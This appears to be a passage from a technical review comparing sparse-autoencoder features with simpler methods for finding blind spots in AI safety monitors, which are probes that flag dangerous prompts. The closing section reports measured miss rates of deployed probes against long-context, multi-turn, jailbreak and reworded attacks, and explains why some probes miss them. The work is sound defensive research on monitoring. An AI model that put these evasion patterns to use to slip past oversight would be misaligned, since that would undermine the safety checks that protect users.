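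## Experiments that set SAE features against simpler methods on the same data

No published study appears to have run slice discovery and SAE error attribution on the same safety probe. The nearest evidence comes from experiments that compare SAE latents with a simpler method on the same texts and task. Most of these experiments test how well the methods recognise a property named in advance, such as whether a sentence is grammatical. A few test how well they propose properties that nobody has named yet, which is closer to looking for a blind spot.

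### Recognising a slice of toxic comments

Zhang and colleagues made the closest comparison in their work on active slice discovery, where a program asks an annotator which errors belong together. They took comments from the Jigsaw toxicity dataset, ran them through Llama 3.1 8B, and represented each comment either by raw activations or by SAE latents. On each representation they trained a neural network and a linear classifier to predict whether a comment belonged to a given slice. Their fullest results are for "disagree", a slice based on readers' reactions:

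| Representation | Classifier | Best accuracy | Labels used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | Neural network | 85.8% | 250 |
| Raw activations | Linear | 81.0% | 3,500 |
| SAE latents | Neural network | 82.2% | 1,460 |
| SAE latents | Linear | 83.0% | 1,000 |

Raw activations did better with the neural network and latents did better with the linear classifier, so neither representation was better overall in this experiment. The neural network needed careful tuning, while the linear classifier on latents needed little or none, so latents have a modest advantage for a developer who is short of time.

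The accuracies are hard to interpret without knowing what share of the comments belong to the slice. If 80% of them don't, a program that always answers "no" is 80% accurate and 81.0% is barely better, whereas 81.0% would be respectable if the split were even. The raw activations also came from the penultimate layer and the latents from the final one, which could explain some of the gap. Each accuracy is the highest that the method reached on the test data at any point during labelling, so the label counts show when each method peaked, not how many labels it needs to reach a given accuracy.

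A more basic limit is that the slices existed before the experiment began. The program learned to recognise "disagree" from examples, and the experiment did not test whether it would have found this slice on its own. The experiment also did not show that a toxicity classifier does worse on these comments, so "disagree" may not be an error slice.

One result probably carries over to monitors. Slices about identity, such as comments mentioning women or Christians, took only a few hundred labels to recognise, while recognition of the "disagree" and "sad" slices had barely improved after 1,000. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the vocabulary that comments in an identity slice share. Support-ticket forms share field headings, so they should be among the easier slices to recognise.

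### SAE probes on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, with 113 yes-or-no classification tasks ranging from spotting the names of basketball players to judging whether one statement follows from another. The classifiers used Gemma-2-9B's activations at one layer, on the last token of each text.

Each SAE probe was a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between positive and negative training examples. The simpler methods used the raw activations and included ordinary logistic regression, nearest neighbours, decision trees and small neural networks. A developer could rank latents by the same difference to shortlist those associated with a monitor's misses.

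The main comparison imitated a developer choosing between methods. For each dataset, Kantamneni and colleagues picked the method that did best on validation data and recorded its AUROC on separate test data. They did this with the simpler methods alone and again with SAE probes included. If SAE probes offered anything beyond the simpler methods, including them should have raised the test AUROC.

They expected SAE probes to lose when data was plentiful, because an SAE's reconstruction discards some information. Their hope was that nameable latents would help under worse conditions, and they tested four kinds:

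| Condition | What they varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plentiful, balanced data | Up to 1,024 training examples | SAE probes chosen for 14 of 113 datasets, slightly lower average score |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful gain |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | No meaningful gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No gain over logistic regression |
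| Shifted inputs | 8 datasets with translated, altered or harder test examples | Often worse than logistic regression |

People who run monitors face all four difficult conditions, because dangerous messages are rare, known misses are rarer, annotators make mistakes, and users write in formats that the training data didn't include. The results for scarce data, unbalanced classes and wrong labels were similar on Llama 3.1 8B. Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight SAE designs released over about two years and found a slight upward trend that wasn't statistically significant.

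The comparison may be somewhat unfair to SAEs because it used a single layer for all tasks, chosen because the simpler methods did best there. If a concept has a clean latent only at another layer, an SAE probe restricted to 16 latents loses more performance than a logistic regression, which can add up thousands of weak signals. Choosing the layer separately for each method would settle this. But an SAE advantage large enough to matter should still have appeared in at least one of the 113 datasets.

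In one of the tasks with shifted inputs, the probe had to detect the phrase "living room", and the test examples were in French. The best single latent had an AUROC of at least 0.99 in English but 0.64 in French, because it was inactive on the French phrase. An error slice defined by a latent could have the same weakness. A rule such as "form template latent active" might retrieve the English support tickets and leave out the French ones, even if the monitor misses both.

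### Removing latents that look spurious

Another possible reason the SAE probes did poorly on shifted inputs was that they relied on spurious latents, which happened to correlate with the label in the training data. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on three tasks. They took the eight latents that best separated the classes, had one language model describe each latent, and had another rank the descriptions by relevance to the task. They then removed latents, starting with the lowest-ranked.

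Keeping only the top latent instead of all eight raised the AUROC on shifted inputs by 0.024 for "living room" and by 0.052 for judging whether a passage answers a question. It didn't help on the third task, recognising politicians, which seems to require all eight. The improvements were small compared with the drop caused by the shift, so spurious latents were probably not its main cause.

The descriptions were also an unreliable guide to which latents to keep. For "living room", the lowest-ranked latent was described as objects and materials from scientific experiments. On the French examples, that latent had the highest AUROC of the eight (0.648), about the same as the latent for living rooms (0.640). A developer who removes latents that look irrelevant could lose a useful one, so it makes sense to measure the monitor again after each removal.

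### Stronger baselines

Kantamneni and colleagues describe several results that favoured SAEs until they improved the simpler method. An earlier report, for example, found that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones on a synthetic dataset about biological weapons. Those SAE probes used each latent's highest activation across all tokens. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their own datasets, the SAE probes' win rate against last-token baselines rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. The win rate fell to 8.7% when they added a simpler probe that also uses all the tokens and learns how much weight to give each one, so much of the SAEs' apparent benefit had come from using more tokens.

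The same thing happened when they looked for faults in datasets, which is closer to finding a monitor's errors. CoLA is a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One SAE latent was active on ungrammatical text, and where it contradicted the label, the label was often wrong. For example, CoLA labels "He will can go" as grammatical. But they also found mislabelled sentences by training an ordinary logistic regression on the same labels and reading the cases where it most confidently disagreed with them.

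To check the labels more widely, they had three language models vote on 1,000 sentences, and the majority disagreed with 25% of the labels. Judged by such votes, the single latent, a probe on 128 latents and the logistic regression were about equally accurate. On the mislabelled sentences alone, the single latent did best and the logistic regression did considerably worse, probably because the regression had learned some of the wrong labels, while the SAE had learned its latents without labels. Since the latent was no more accurate overall, it must have done worse than the regression on the correctly labelled sentences.

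This suggests a limited use for latents in error analysis. Most of the worst individual errors in Spotlight's Amazon reviews were labelling mistakes, and some of a monitor's 50 apparent misses may be too. A latent that contradicts the label can indicate which messages to reread first, though a person should still decide whether the label is wrong.

Another dataset contained human and ChatGPT text. One latent told them apart with an AUROC of 0.82 but was mostly active on punctuation. From this, Kantamneni and colleagues found that the latent worked because the ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space. They later found the same cause without an SAE by running the logistic regression over 2.8 million tokens of general text and listing the highest-scoring tokens, which were mainly punctuation.

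Any company with a linear probe can try this. To investigate misses, the developer would list the tokens with the lowest scores. If field headings such as "Category" and "Priority" were near the top of the list, the support-ticket problem would be fairly obvious. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that this method shows only the strongest influence on the classifier, while an SAE can separate several influences of different strengths. If the headings were only the third strongest influence, the list might not include them.

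### Deleting words instead of latents

Kantamneni and colleagues count SHIFT among the few cases where SAEs had been shown to help with a practical task. In SHIFT, a person examines the SAE latents that most affect a classifier and removes those irrelevant to its task. Retraining the classifier afterwards is optional.

The original test used short biographies of nurses and professors, with training data in which gender perfectly predicted profession. A probe trained on this data was 63% accurate on biographies where gender and profession were unrelated, compared with 93% for a probe trained on unbiased data. Removing 55 latents closed most of this gap, and retraining then raised accuracy to 93%.

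A later re-run of the experiment compared this with simpler repairs. The last column gives the accuracy on whichever combination of gender and profession came out worst:

| Repair | Accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all 55 latents | 88.5% | 76% |
| Remove only the 10 latents at the word-embedding layer | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| Remove only the other 45 latents | 84% | 58.5% |
| Delete gendered words and train a probe at the same layer | 86.5% | not given |
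| Delete gendered words and train a probe at an earlier layer | 93.7% | 89.2% |

At the word-embedding layer, the model hasn't yet combined information from different words, so latents there can respond only to individual words. Removing ten of these latents accounted for most of SHIFT's effect. The bias was largely in words such as "she" and "Mr", and deleting those words from the training data worked about as well as removing latents. This dataset is therefore too easy to show that an SAE is needed, though the experiment doesn't show that SHIFT fails.

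The developer of the support-ticket monitor can run the same check by removing the field headings from the 28 missed forms. If the monitor then flags most of them, the headings caused the misses, and the developer has learned this without an SAE.

Someone has to suspect certain words before deleting them, but could in principle notice gender in a list of influential latents without having thought of it before. Neither version of the experiment tested this, because the researchers had introduced the bias themselves and already knew about it.

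### Known and unknown concepts

After results like these, and after Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give SAE research lower priority, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) replied in *Position* that critics had mostly tested SAEs on the wrong kind of task. In detection and steering, the researcher starts with a concept, whereas in discovery the researcher starts with an outcome and looks for concepts associated with it. They argue that SAEs may be poor at detection and steering but still very good at discovery.

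They argue that a detector for a known concept starts at a disadvantage if it uses SAE latents, because the SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activation. But they also argue that an SAE supplies thousands of candidate concepts, from which a researcher can select those that predict the outcome, while a logistic regression on raw activations produces only an unnamed direction.

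They also argue that an unreliable latent does less harm in discovery than in monitoring. Once "support-ticket form" is on the list of candidates, someone can tag the forms directly and count the misses, so it doesn't matter much if the latent was inactive on a third of the forms. A monitor that relied on the latent would miss those forms.

Their main evidence that SAEs help with discovery is a study of news headlines. The researchers trained an SAE on text embeddings, selected latents that predicted how many readers a headline attracted, described those latents in words and tested the descriptions. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model, topic modelling or counting word sequences. The same method would suit a monitor if the latents were selected to predict whether the monitor caught or missed each example. The same five people wrote the headline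 study and the argument it supports, so the evidence isn't independent.

Peng and colleagues accept that the division between known and unknown concepts may be too neat, and that some researchers consider known concepts more important. The division seems useful for blind spots, though. Finding them is a discovery problem, because the developer knows which messages the monitor missed but not what they have in common. The 113 classification tasks are therefore weaker evidence against SAEs here than they would be if the developer wanted to replace its probe.

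However, discovery also calls for comparing SAEs with different methods. Domino and Spotlight, like an SAE, propose groups that nobody has named. Beating logistic regression at naming concepts is easy because logistic regression doesn't name any. *CB-SLICE* doesn't settle how SAEs compare with Domino and Spotlight either, since people chose its concepts in advance.

### Comparing two sets of texts

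*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test of the discovery argument. The researchers passed documents through Llama 3.3 70B and recorded each SAE latent's highest activation across the tokens of each document. This gives every document an embedding with more than 60,000 coordinates, most of which have a written description.

The SAE method compares two collections by calculating how often each latent is active in each one and listing the largest differences. For the support-ticket monitor, the two collections would be the missed and the caught messages. The template latent from the earlier example is active on 58% of the missed messages (29 of 50) and 3% of the caught ones (31 of 950), so it would rank near the top.

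GPT-5 compared the top five latents with the known differences between collections, such as film descriptions from different genres. It gave 1 point for a match and 0.5 for a related idea. Scores averaged 0.75 for film genres and 0.8 for differences in tone.

Jiang and colleagues then compared different chatbots' responses to the same prompts, without knowing beforehand how the chatbots differed. Their baselines had a language model read pairs of responses and propose differences, which it then summarised or clustered. A separate language model checked how often each proposed property occurred. The SAE's proposals had larger verified differences on average, and the baselines used two to eight times as many tokens. One proposal was that Grok-4 asks users to clarify ambiguous questions more often than other models do.

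Part of the saving comes from reusing embeddings across many comparisons. A company with one monitor that missed 50 messages would benefit less, because a language model needs little compute to read that many.

Their test with planted patterns is the nearest to a blind spot. They hid 10 unusual texts among 990 ordinary ones. The unusual texts paired Croatian with emojis, baseball rules with slang, and conservative economics with an academic tone. To find such pairings, they scored pairs of latents by normalised pointwise mutual information:

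NPMI(i, j) = log[ P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)) ] / −log P(i, j)

where P(i) is the share of texts in which latent i is active and P(i, j) is the share in which both are. The score is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they only ever occur together. They then discarded pairs with similar descriptions, such as "dog" and "pet".

The same formula can relate a property to the monitor's misses. In the support-ticket example, 4% of the dangerous messages are forms, 5% are misses and 2.8% are both. The ratio inside the logarithm is 0.028 / (0.04 × 0.05) = 14, and the score is 0.74, which is above the cut-off of 0.6 that Jiang and colleagues used on real data.

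The SAE recovered the planted pairings, which is encouraging because the planted texts were only 1% of the collection. The language-model baseline, which read the whole collection and proposed correlations, found them only in some orderings of the texts. With the SAE, however, there are almost two billion possible pairs of described latents, and a person still has to look through the list of high-scoring ones. The result doesn't show how near the top of that list the right pairs were.

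Jiang and colleagues compared SAE clustering with a baseline of embedding models on 960 synthetic news paragraphs that varied in topic, sentiment, time frame and style. The embedding models mostly grouped the paragraphs by topic. The SAE could separate them by each of the four properties once the researchers restricted it to latents with relevant descriptions. This addresses the problem in the twelve-message example, where an embedding that reflected only topic hid the differences in format. But the researchers had to specify which property to group by, and a developer who already suspects that format matters can tag the messages by format without an SAE.

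The flexibility of SAE features came with less sharply defined clusters in an example using 1,000 answers to maths problems. Ordinary embeddings grouped the answers by subject, such as money or time, while the SAE grouped them by style of reasoning. A language model that saw only the cluster descriptions put answers back in the right group 42% to 98% of the time for the ordinary clusters and 55% to 75% for the SAE clusters. The average was higher for the ordinary clusters.

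The service that supplied the SAE accepted at most 2,048 tokens, far too few for an attack buried in a very long prompt. About 4,000 of the SAE's 65,536 latents had no description, possibly because the supplier had removed many harmful features. Those could be the latents a developer would need to explain why a monitor misses dangerous messages.

### An SAE trained with performance in view

The methods so far train the SAE without using errors, then look for a connection between its features and errors. In *BehaviorBox*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) include performance in the SAE's input to find where one language model predicts text better than another. This brings the SAE closer to a slice discovery method. For each word in a large collection of text, they joined a 768-number embedding of the word in context to the two models' probabilities for that word, then trained an SAE with 3,000 latents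 on the combined vectors.

The two probabilities would have had little influence among 770 numbers, so the researchers scaled them up to 70% of the input's total magnitude. This setting works much like Domino's γ, which controls how much errors count relative to content. They then kept only latents whose top words showed a clear gap between the two models.

Tjuatja and Neubig found the largest number of distinct groups when they compared Llama 2 and OLMo 2 models of the same size, even though the models' average performance was nearly the same. Many of these groups were about punctuation, spacing and formatting. They then turned eight of the groups into predictions about which strings each model would write more often, and six were supported at the 5% significance level.

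A monitor's loss on each message could replace the two probabilities. It is unclear whether this would beat ordinary slice discovery. Tjuatja and Neubig judged their method largely by reading the groups it produced, and clustering the same 770 numbers might have produced similar groups.

### Detecting and explaining robot failures

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) uses SAE latents both to detect failures and to explain them, so the two abilities can be compared directly. It studies models that control robot arms from camera images and written instructions. Ahmed and colleagues trained SAEs on the models' activations and gave latents names from a fixed list, such as "gripper closing next". They accepted a name only if it was correct at least 90% of the time on new runs. A monitor then raised an alarm when the pattern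 of named latents resembled a failure.

In simulation with the model π0.5, they compared this monitor with one that read the full activations, using 77 failures and 88 successes:

| Measure | Named latents | Full activations |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.991 | 0.988 |
| Failures caught | 99% | 95% |
| Successful runs with a false alarm | 3% | 6% |
| Median delay after the failure began | 10 steps | 25 steps |

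The AUROCs are effectively tied, and the difference in false alarms is only two or three runs, but restricting the monitor to named inputs did not measurably hurt its performance. Results on two other models were broadly similar. On a physical robot, neither monitor was clearly better than chance in the main test.

Explaining the failures was much harder. Ahmed and colleagues split each alarm into contributions from the named concepts, measured against an average successful run, and had a language model write a short diagnosis from this record. For the model OpenVLA, the diagnosis gave the right type of failure in 15 of 48 cases, while a simple mechanical rule applied to the same record got 16 right. For π0.5, the language model was right in 33% of cases and the rule in 36%.

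The language model mostly described the record accurately, and 85% to 89% of its answers about OpenVLA matched it. But the record often lacked the information needed to tell one type of failure from another, because the list of concepts didn't cover the relevant stages of the task. In Peng and colleagues' terms, the concepts were known beforehand, so this experiment doesn't test whether an SAE can propose the missing ones.

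Linear probes trained on labelled data are a simpler option for concepts that are already on a list. On the physical robot, they could detect every listed concept from the activations. A developer who suspects five causes of missed messages could likewise train a small probe for each, such as terseness or routine customer service, and compare the probes' scores on missed and caught messages.

### Why good classification doesn't guarantee a good explanation

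The robot monitor could be almost perfect at raising alarms and still explain most failures wrongly, because an alarm needs only the total score to be right. Many different sets of contributions can add up to the same total, so a correct total doesn't guarantee that the right concept will be near the top of the list, as an explanation requires.

A latent can also be a poor classifier and still lead to the right explanation. Suppose one is active on only 20 of the 40 support-ticket forms, including 14 that the monitor missed, and on five unrelated messages. Its recall on forms is only 50%, but a person who read ten of those 25 messages could expect to see about eight forms, and would probably recognise the blind spot within minutes.

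A test of error finding should therefore measure whether a person given the top few results would identify the cause, and how many useless results they would have to read first. None of these experiments measured this for a monitor's errors. Jiang and colleagues came closest with their planted texts, but they compared SAE features with a language model reading the collection and did not test Domino or Spotlight.

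## Whether the descriptions drawn from slices and latents are right

A slice discovery method returns a group of messages, and error attribution returns latents, each with some texts that activate it. A person or a model then has to work out what these examples have in common and write a description, such as "the monitor fails on support-ticket forms". The company acts on that description, for example by collecting more forms for the training data, so a wrong description can waste the effort even if the tool grouped the errors well.

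### A test with fifteen readers

Johnson and colleagues measured how often people get this step right. They trained an image classifier on everyday photographs from COCO, without planting any failures, and chose five objects it had to detect: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each object they took the top four slices from Domino, the top four from PlaneSpot and four random samples of missed images, for 60 slices in all.

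Fifteen computer science students with some experience of machine learning saw 12 slices each, and three students described each slice. A slice appeared as 20 photographs with the classifier's errors marked, and the students didn't know which method had produced it. For each slice, they described one group of images on which they thought the classifier did badly, then selected the photographs that fit the description.

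This produced 180 descriptions to check. For each one, the researchers ranked photographs of the object by their CLIP similarity to the description, looked through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that matched. They counted a description as correct if the classifier's accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower on the matching images than on a comparison sample of the same object. They found enough matching images to judge 136 of the descriptions, with 15 as the minimum.

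| Source of the slice | Correct descriptions | Images that fit the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |

Only Domino differed significantly from random errors. The p-value was below 0.001, but this probably overstates the certainty, because the test treated the descriptions as independent even though each slice had three readers and each reader described twelve slices. The students were judging photographs of familiar objects, and a slice of long conversations takes much more effort to read, so people may do worse with a text monitor's errors. But reviewers who know the monitor's subject might do better than students.

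Readers often disagreed about what a slice showed. For slices from Domino and PlaneSpot, all three readers gave equivalent descriptions only 25% of the time, as they did for "broccoli on pizza", and gave three different ones 30% of the time. A company could have several people describe each slice separately and treat every description as a hypothesis to test.

### Why a coherent slice can mislead

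Johnson and colleagues found no sign that slices whose members clearly belong together led to better descriptions. The rank correlation between the number of matching images and the size of the performance gap was 0.08, which is close to no relationship. Descriptions that fit at least 15 of the 20 images were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of Domino and PlaneSpot slices.

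The researchers suspect that this comes from the way the tools choose a slice's members. A tool that looks for errors can pick out the failures in a group and leave out the successes. Suppose 220 of the company's dangerous prose messages mention medication and the monitor misses 5 of them. A tool might return those 5 misses and one message that the monitor caught. Every message in the slice mentions medication, and the monitor missed 83% of them. Yet it missed only 2.3% of the full 220, the same as for prose in general. Reading the slice can't reveal this, because the evidence is in the 214 messages that the tool left out.

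### Latents that stay silent on matching texts

Latent labels have a similar problem. The score usually measures how well a language model can use the label to predict which texts in a mixed set activate the latent. The non-activating texts in that set are typically random, so most of them have nothing to do with the label. A high score therefore shows that the label fits the activating texts, but the latent could still fail to activate on many other texts that fit the label equally well.

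Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how likely a latent is to activate on texts similar to those known to activate it, which they call its sensitivity. For each latent, they collected 15 short activating texts, had GPT-4.1-mini write ten more like them, and counted how many of the new texts activated the latent. GPT-4.1-mini wasn't given the latents' labels, so a bad label couldn't affect the result.

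Their main test used an SAE with a million latents for the model Gemma 2 2B. Among 1,347 latents with a label score of at least 0.9, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. To check that the new texts weren't bad imitations, annotators compared some of those that failed to activate the latent with the originals, without knowing which were which. They rated 79% of these failures indistinguishable from the originals, against 83% for texts that did activate the latent.

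Only 6% of the well-labelled latents had low sensitivity, but Tian and colleagues had already excluded about 79% of the sample. They removed latents that were too rare to supply 15 examples from two million tokens and latents that often failed on shortened versions of their own examples. A latent for an unusual format, or one that depends on a long context, would probably be among those removed. Average sensitivity was also lower in wider SAEs, at 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million latents compared with 0.92 to 0.94 for those with 65,000.

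One reason a latent may not activate on text containing its concept is that other latents outrank it. Many SAEs keep only the k highest-scoring latents on each input and set the rest to zero. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* by paraphrasing texts for SAEs trained on GPT-2. Latents that scored just above the cutoff on the original text were set to zero on the paraphrase 94% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those furthest above it. For less common latents, average sensitivity fell from 0.645 to 0.497 as k rose from 32 to 128, and the SAE's width made little difference.

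Tian and colleagues found roughly the opposite: wider SAEs had less sensitive latents, and SAEs with more active latents did slightly better. The studies used different models, different kinds of SAE and latents of very different frequency, so the results may not conflict. But developers can't yet predict a latent's sensitivity from the SAE's design, so they should test the few latents that matter.

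Competition between latents could also distort a miss rate. Suppose latents for fear and violence outrank the template latent on forms that contain a vivid plea. The template latent might then be active on only 24 of the 40 forms, mostly those with weaker pleas. If the monitor missed 22 of those 24 forms and 6 of the other 16, a developer who counted only the forms on which the latent was active would estimate a miss rate of 92% instead of 70%.

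### How far to trust a label

In *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), three interpretability researchers judged the machine-written labels for an SAE with 16,384 latents. Each inspected a sample by hand, and a classifier extended their judgments to the rest. By these judgments, 45% to 51% of the latents had good labels. Most of the others were active on texts with no recognisable pattern, so no label could have described them. The percentages are rough because the classifier often disagreed with a reference set that one author had prepared with a language model's help.

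When checked against the reference set, a rule based on the automatic scores wrongly passed 58% of the patternless latents as well explained. A developer with a shortlist of latents therefore has good reason to read the activating texts and not rely on a high label score.

The order of reading seems to matter too. One of the three researchers read a machine-written summary, "missing", before looking at the texts, then searched for that pattern, found few matches and rejected the label. The researcher later noticed that phrases such as "citation omitted" expressed the same idea, and reversed three judgments in this way. The two who read the texts first did not have this problem. Three people are too few to establish a general rule, but it is easy to write a description before looking at the label.

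Kim and colleagues also describe a gap that is hard to see from one latent alone. A latent was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "static", but not on "state", which had its own latent. A researcher noticed this by comparing the two latents side by side.

Several latents can also share a label. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) examined 722 latents labelled by human experts and found only 235 different labels. About 82% of the latents shared their label with at least one other, and 101 were labelled "plural nouns". The latents came from many layers of two models, so some repetition is natural, and a developer working with one SAE would probably see less of it. Still, a latent labelled "form template" may be one of several that each cover some of the forms, so the developer should look for the others before assuming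 that one covers them all.

### Reasoning features that followed surface cues

A label can name the wrong property when two properties usually occur together. Several earlier studies looked for "reasoning features" by finding latents that are much more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. But such reasoning often contains words like "wait", "let" and "therefore", and a latent that responds only to these words would pass the same test.

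Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, repeated this kind of selection for 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, and took the top 100 latents from each. They inserted a few of each latent's most activating tokens into ordinary web text, which made 45% to 90% of the latents measurably more active, depending on the combination. These figures include small effects and use the strongest result from several ways of inserting the tokens, so the share of latents that respond mainly to words is probably lower. In the combination where the figure was 45%, about half of those latents showed a large effect.

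The researchers put 248 of the remaining latents through a harder test. Gemini 3 Pro guessed what each latent responded to, then wrote two kinds of counterexample: texts without reasoning that should activate it, and paraphrases of reasoning that should not activate it. One of the texts without reasoning was a complaint about a noisy coffee machine, phrased as if someone were thinking aloud. None of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature.

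This standard was strict because Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, so even a latent that tracked reasoning well but imperfectly might have failed. Ma and colleagues accept that a model could represent reasoning across many latents, which a test of single latents can't detect.

A surface cue may be what the developer needs to find when looking for a blind spot. If the words "Category" and "Priority" lower the monitor's score, a latent that responds only to those words has led the developer to the cause. But labeling that latent "support-ticket form" would be a mistake, because the developer might then collect forms with other headings and conclude that the monitor has no problem with forms.

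The developer can test this by adding the two words to a prose message the monitor caught and renaming the headings in a form it missed. If the monitor now misses the prose message and catches the form, the words probably caused the original miss. If neither result changes, the description needs to mention something else, such as the layout.

### Measuring the complete group

The best way to check one of these descriptions is to recalculate the monitor's miss rate on all the messages that fit it, including those the monitor handled correctly. The developer first writes the description as a criterion that someone could apply without knowing the monitor's verdict.

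Collecting the messages used to be the expensive part. SemSlicer, a tool that Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024) introduced in *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, does it with language models:

1. The user enters a criterion, such as "support-ticket form".
2. The program turns it into a yes-or-no question, which the user can edit.
3. It can add a few example texts with answers, supplied by a stronger model.
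4. A cheaper model answers the question for every text in the dataset.

The user can then compare the classifier's performance on the "yes" texts with its overall performance. Yang and colleagues used Fisher's exact test, which gives a p-value for the difference between two proportions and works for small counts.

The SemSlicer paper tested its method on 26 known groups in four datasets of reviews, toxic comments and hate speech. The best fully automatic version had an average F1 score of 71.6%. (F1 combines precision and recall, and 100% is perfect.) The classifiers did significantly worse on 7 of the 26 groups, and SemSlicer's versions of the groups revealed all 7, with one false alarm. For 6,000 comments, the most expensive version cost $9.56 per criterion, compared with an estimated $432 for crowdworkers. The tests used language models from 2024 or earlier, and current ones should make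 fewer mistakes.

Imperfect labelling was good enough because moderate mistakes shrink a large gap without hiding it. Suppose the labelling model finds 30 of the 40 support-ticket forms and wrongly includes 14 prose messages, for an F1 score of 71%. If its mistakes are unrelated to the monitor's, the 44 messages it labels as forms will contain about 21 misses, a miss rate of 48% compared with 3% for all other messages. This is below the forms' true miss rate of 70%, but the blind spot is still obvious. If the labelling model tends to overlook the same forms as the monitor, the estimate could be badly off, so a person should check a sample of both "yes" and "no" answers.

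Johnson and colleagues' own check shows the risk of measuring only part of a group. They tried three combinations of ways to retrieve matching images and images to compare them with, and the share of correct descriptions ranged from 37% to 68%. Ranking by similarity seems to favour clear, typical pictures. The classifier detected broccoli in 88% of the 100 images most similar to "a photo of broccoli", but in only 58% of all broccoli images. Domino came first under all three combinations, so the comparison between methods is more reliable than the percentages.

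*LADDER* (2024), a method for image classifiers, has a language model write the hypotheses and the sentences used to test them. It averages the embeddings of the test sentences, uses this average to identify images that lack the hypothesized attribute, and measures the error on those images. This saves a person's time but relies on embedding similarity to decide which images lack the attribute.

With only 1,000 dangerous messages, the company can label all of them for each candidate description. Suppose three people read the same slice of missed forms and describe it as support-ticket forms, messages with headings, and messages of under 40 words. The medication slice supplies a fourth candidate:

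| Description | Messages that fit | Missed | Miss rate | Miss rate without the forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support-ticket form | 40 | 28 | 70% | n/a |
| Has headings | 60 | 29 | 48% | 5% (1 of 20) |
| Under 40 words | 150 | 24 | 16% | 2.5% (3 of 120) |
| Prose that mentions medication | 220 | 5 | 2.3% | 2.3% |

The medication description fails immediately. The monitor's miss rate on messages that fit each of the other three is well above the overall 5%, and "has headings" would pass a test that required a gap of 20 points. But once the developer removes the forms, the monitor does about as well on the remaining messages as on prose in general, so "support-ticket form" is the best of the three descriptions.

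The developer can check a latent's label the same way. When the developer defines the group by "support-ticket form" instead of "template latent active", it includes the 16 forms on which the latent was inactive, and the miss rate returns to 70%.

Writing the criterion often takes more than one attempt. In a case study by Yang and colleagues, a researcher asked SemSlicer for texts about gender and received many that merely contained gendered pronouns. The researcher then realised that they wanted texts about power imbalance, and reran SemSlicer with that criterion. Each revision is a new hypothesis, so the final version needs to be tested on messages that were not used in the search.

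Some properties also come in degrees. Two people may disagree about whether a message is "terse", and a yes-or-no criterion requires an arbitrary cutoff. GH-ESD avoids this by checking whether errors rise as inputs match a description more closely. The company can do the same for message length by counting words and comparing miss rates for messages of under 20 words, 20 to 40 words, and so on. If terseness causes the misses, the rate should rise steadily as messages get shorter, in prose messages as well as forms.

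## What is known about the failures of real safety monitors

Probes now screen real traffic at large AI companies. Kramár and colleagues say that their experiments informed the probes running in public versions of Gemini. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of research papers, reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic have deployed systems in which a probe checks everything first and a larger model then examines some cases.

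Researchers have published a fair number of failures of real safety monitors. They found most of these failures by sorting a test set into categories recorded beforehand, and a few by reading errors or writing difficult prompts. They found none by clustering, and they have mostly used SAE latents to find faults in training data.

### Google DeepMind's probes for cyberattack requests

Kramár and colleagues tested their probes on nine kinds of prompt, five containing attacks and four harmless. They trained on five of the nine kinds and set the thresholds on only two, short attacks and ordinary short requests. The table compares the simple averaging probe, which missed nearly every long attack, with the probe they eventually selected and with Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a monitor. (A jailbreak is wording meant to get a model past its refusals.)

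| Kind of prompt | Error | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks | Miss | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts | Miss | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks over several turns | Miss | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | Miss | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks reworded by a language model | Miss | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Ordinary short coding requests | False alarm | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
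| Ordinary requests in very long prompts | False alarm | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions | False alarm | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless security conversations | False alarm | 8.2% | 11.5% | 19.7% |

The selected probe scores windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest score, so the surrounding code can't dilute the score of a short request. This reduced the miss rate on long attacks from 99% to 3% without any long prompts in the training data. But the probe missed 42.5% of the reworded attacks, only slightly fewer than the averaging probe. It also missed a quarter of the multi-turn attacks, even though the training data included some.

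Another probe, which adds up the highest token scores from 20 learned detectors, had the opposite problem. It caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts. In a prompt of nearly a million tokens, some tokens will probably score high by chance. A developer who checked only for missed attacks would have found no errors on long prompts.

Text monitors have similar weaknesses. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model, missed 11% of short attacks but 55% of long ones.

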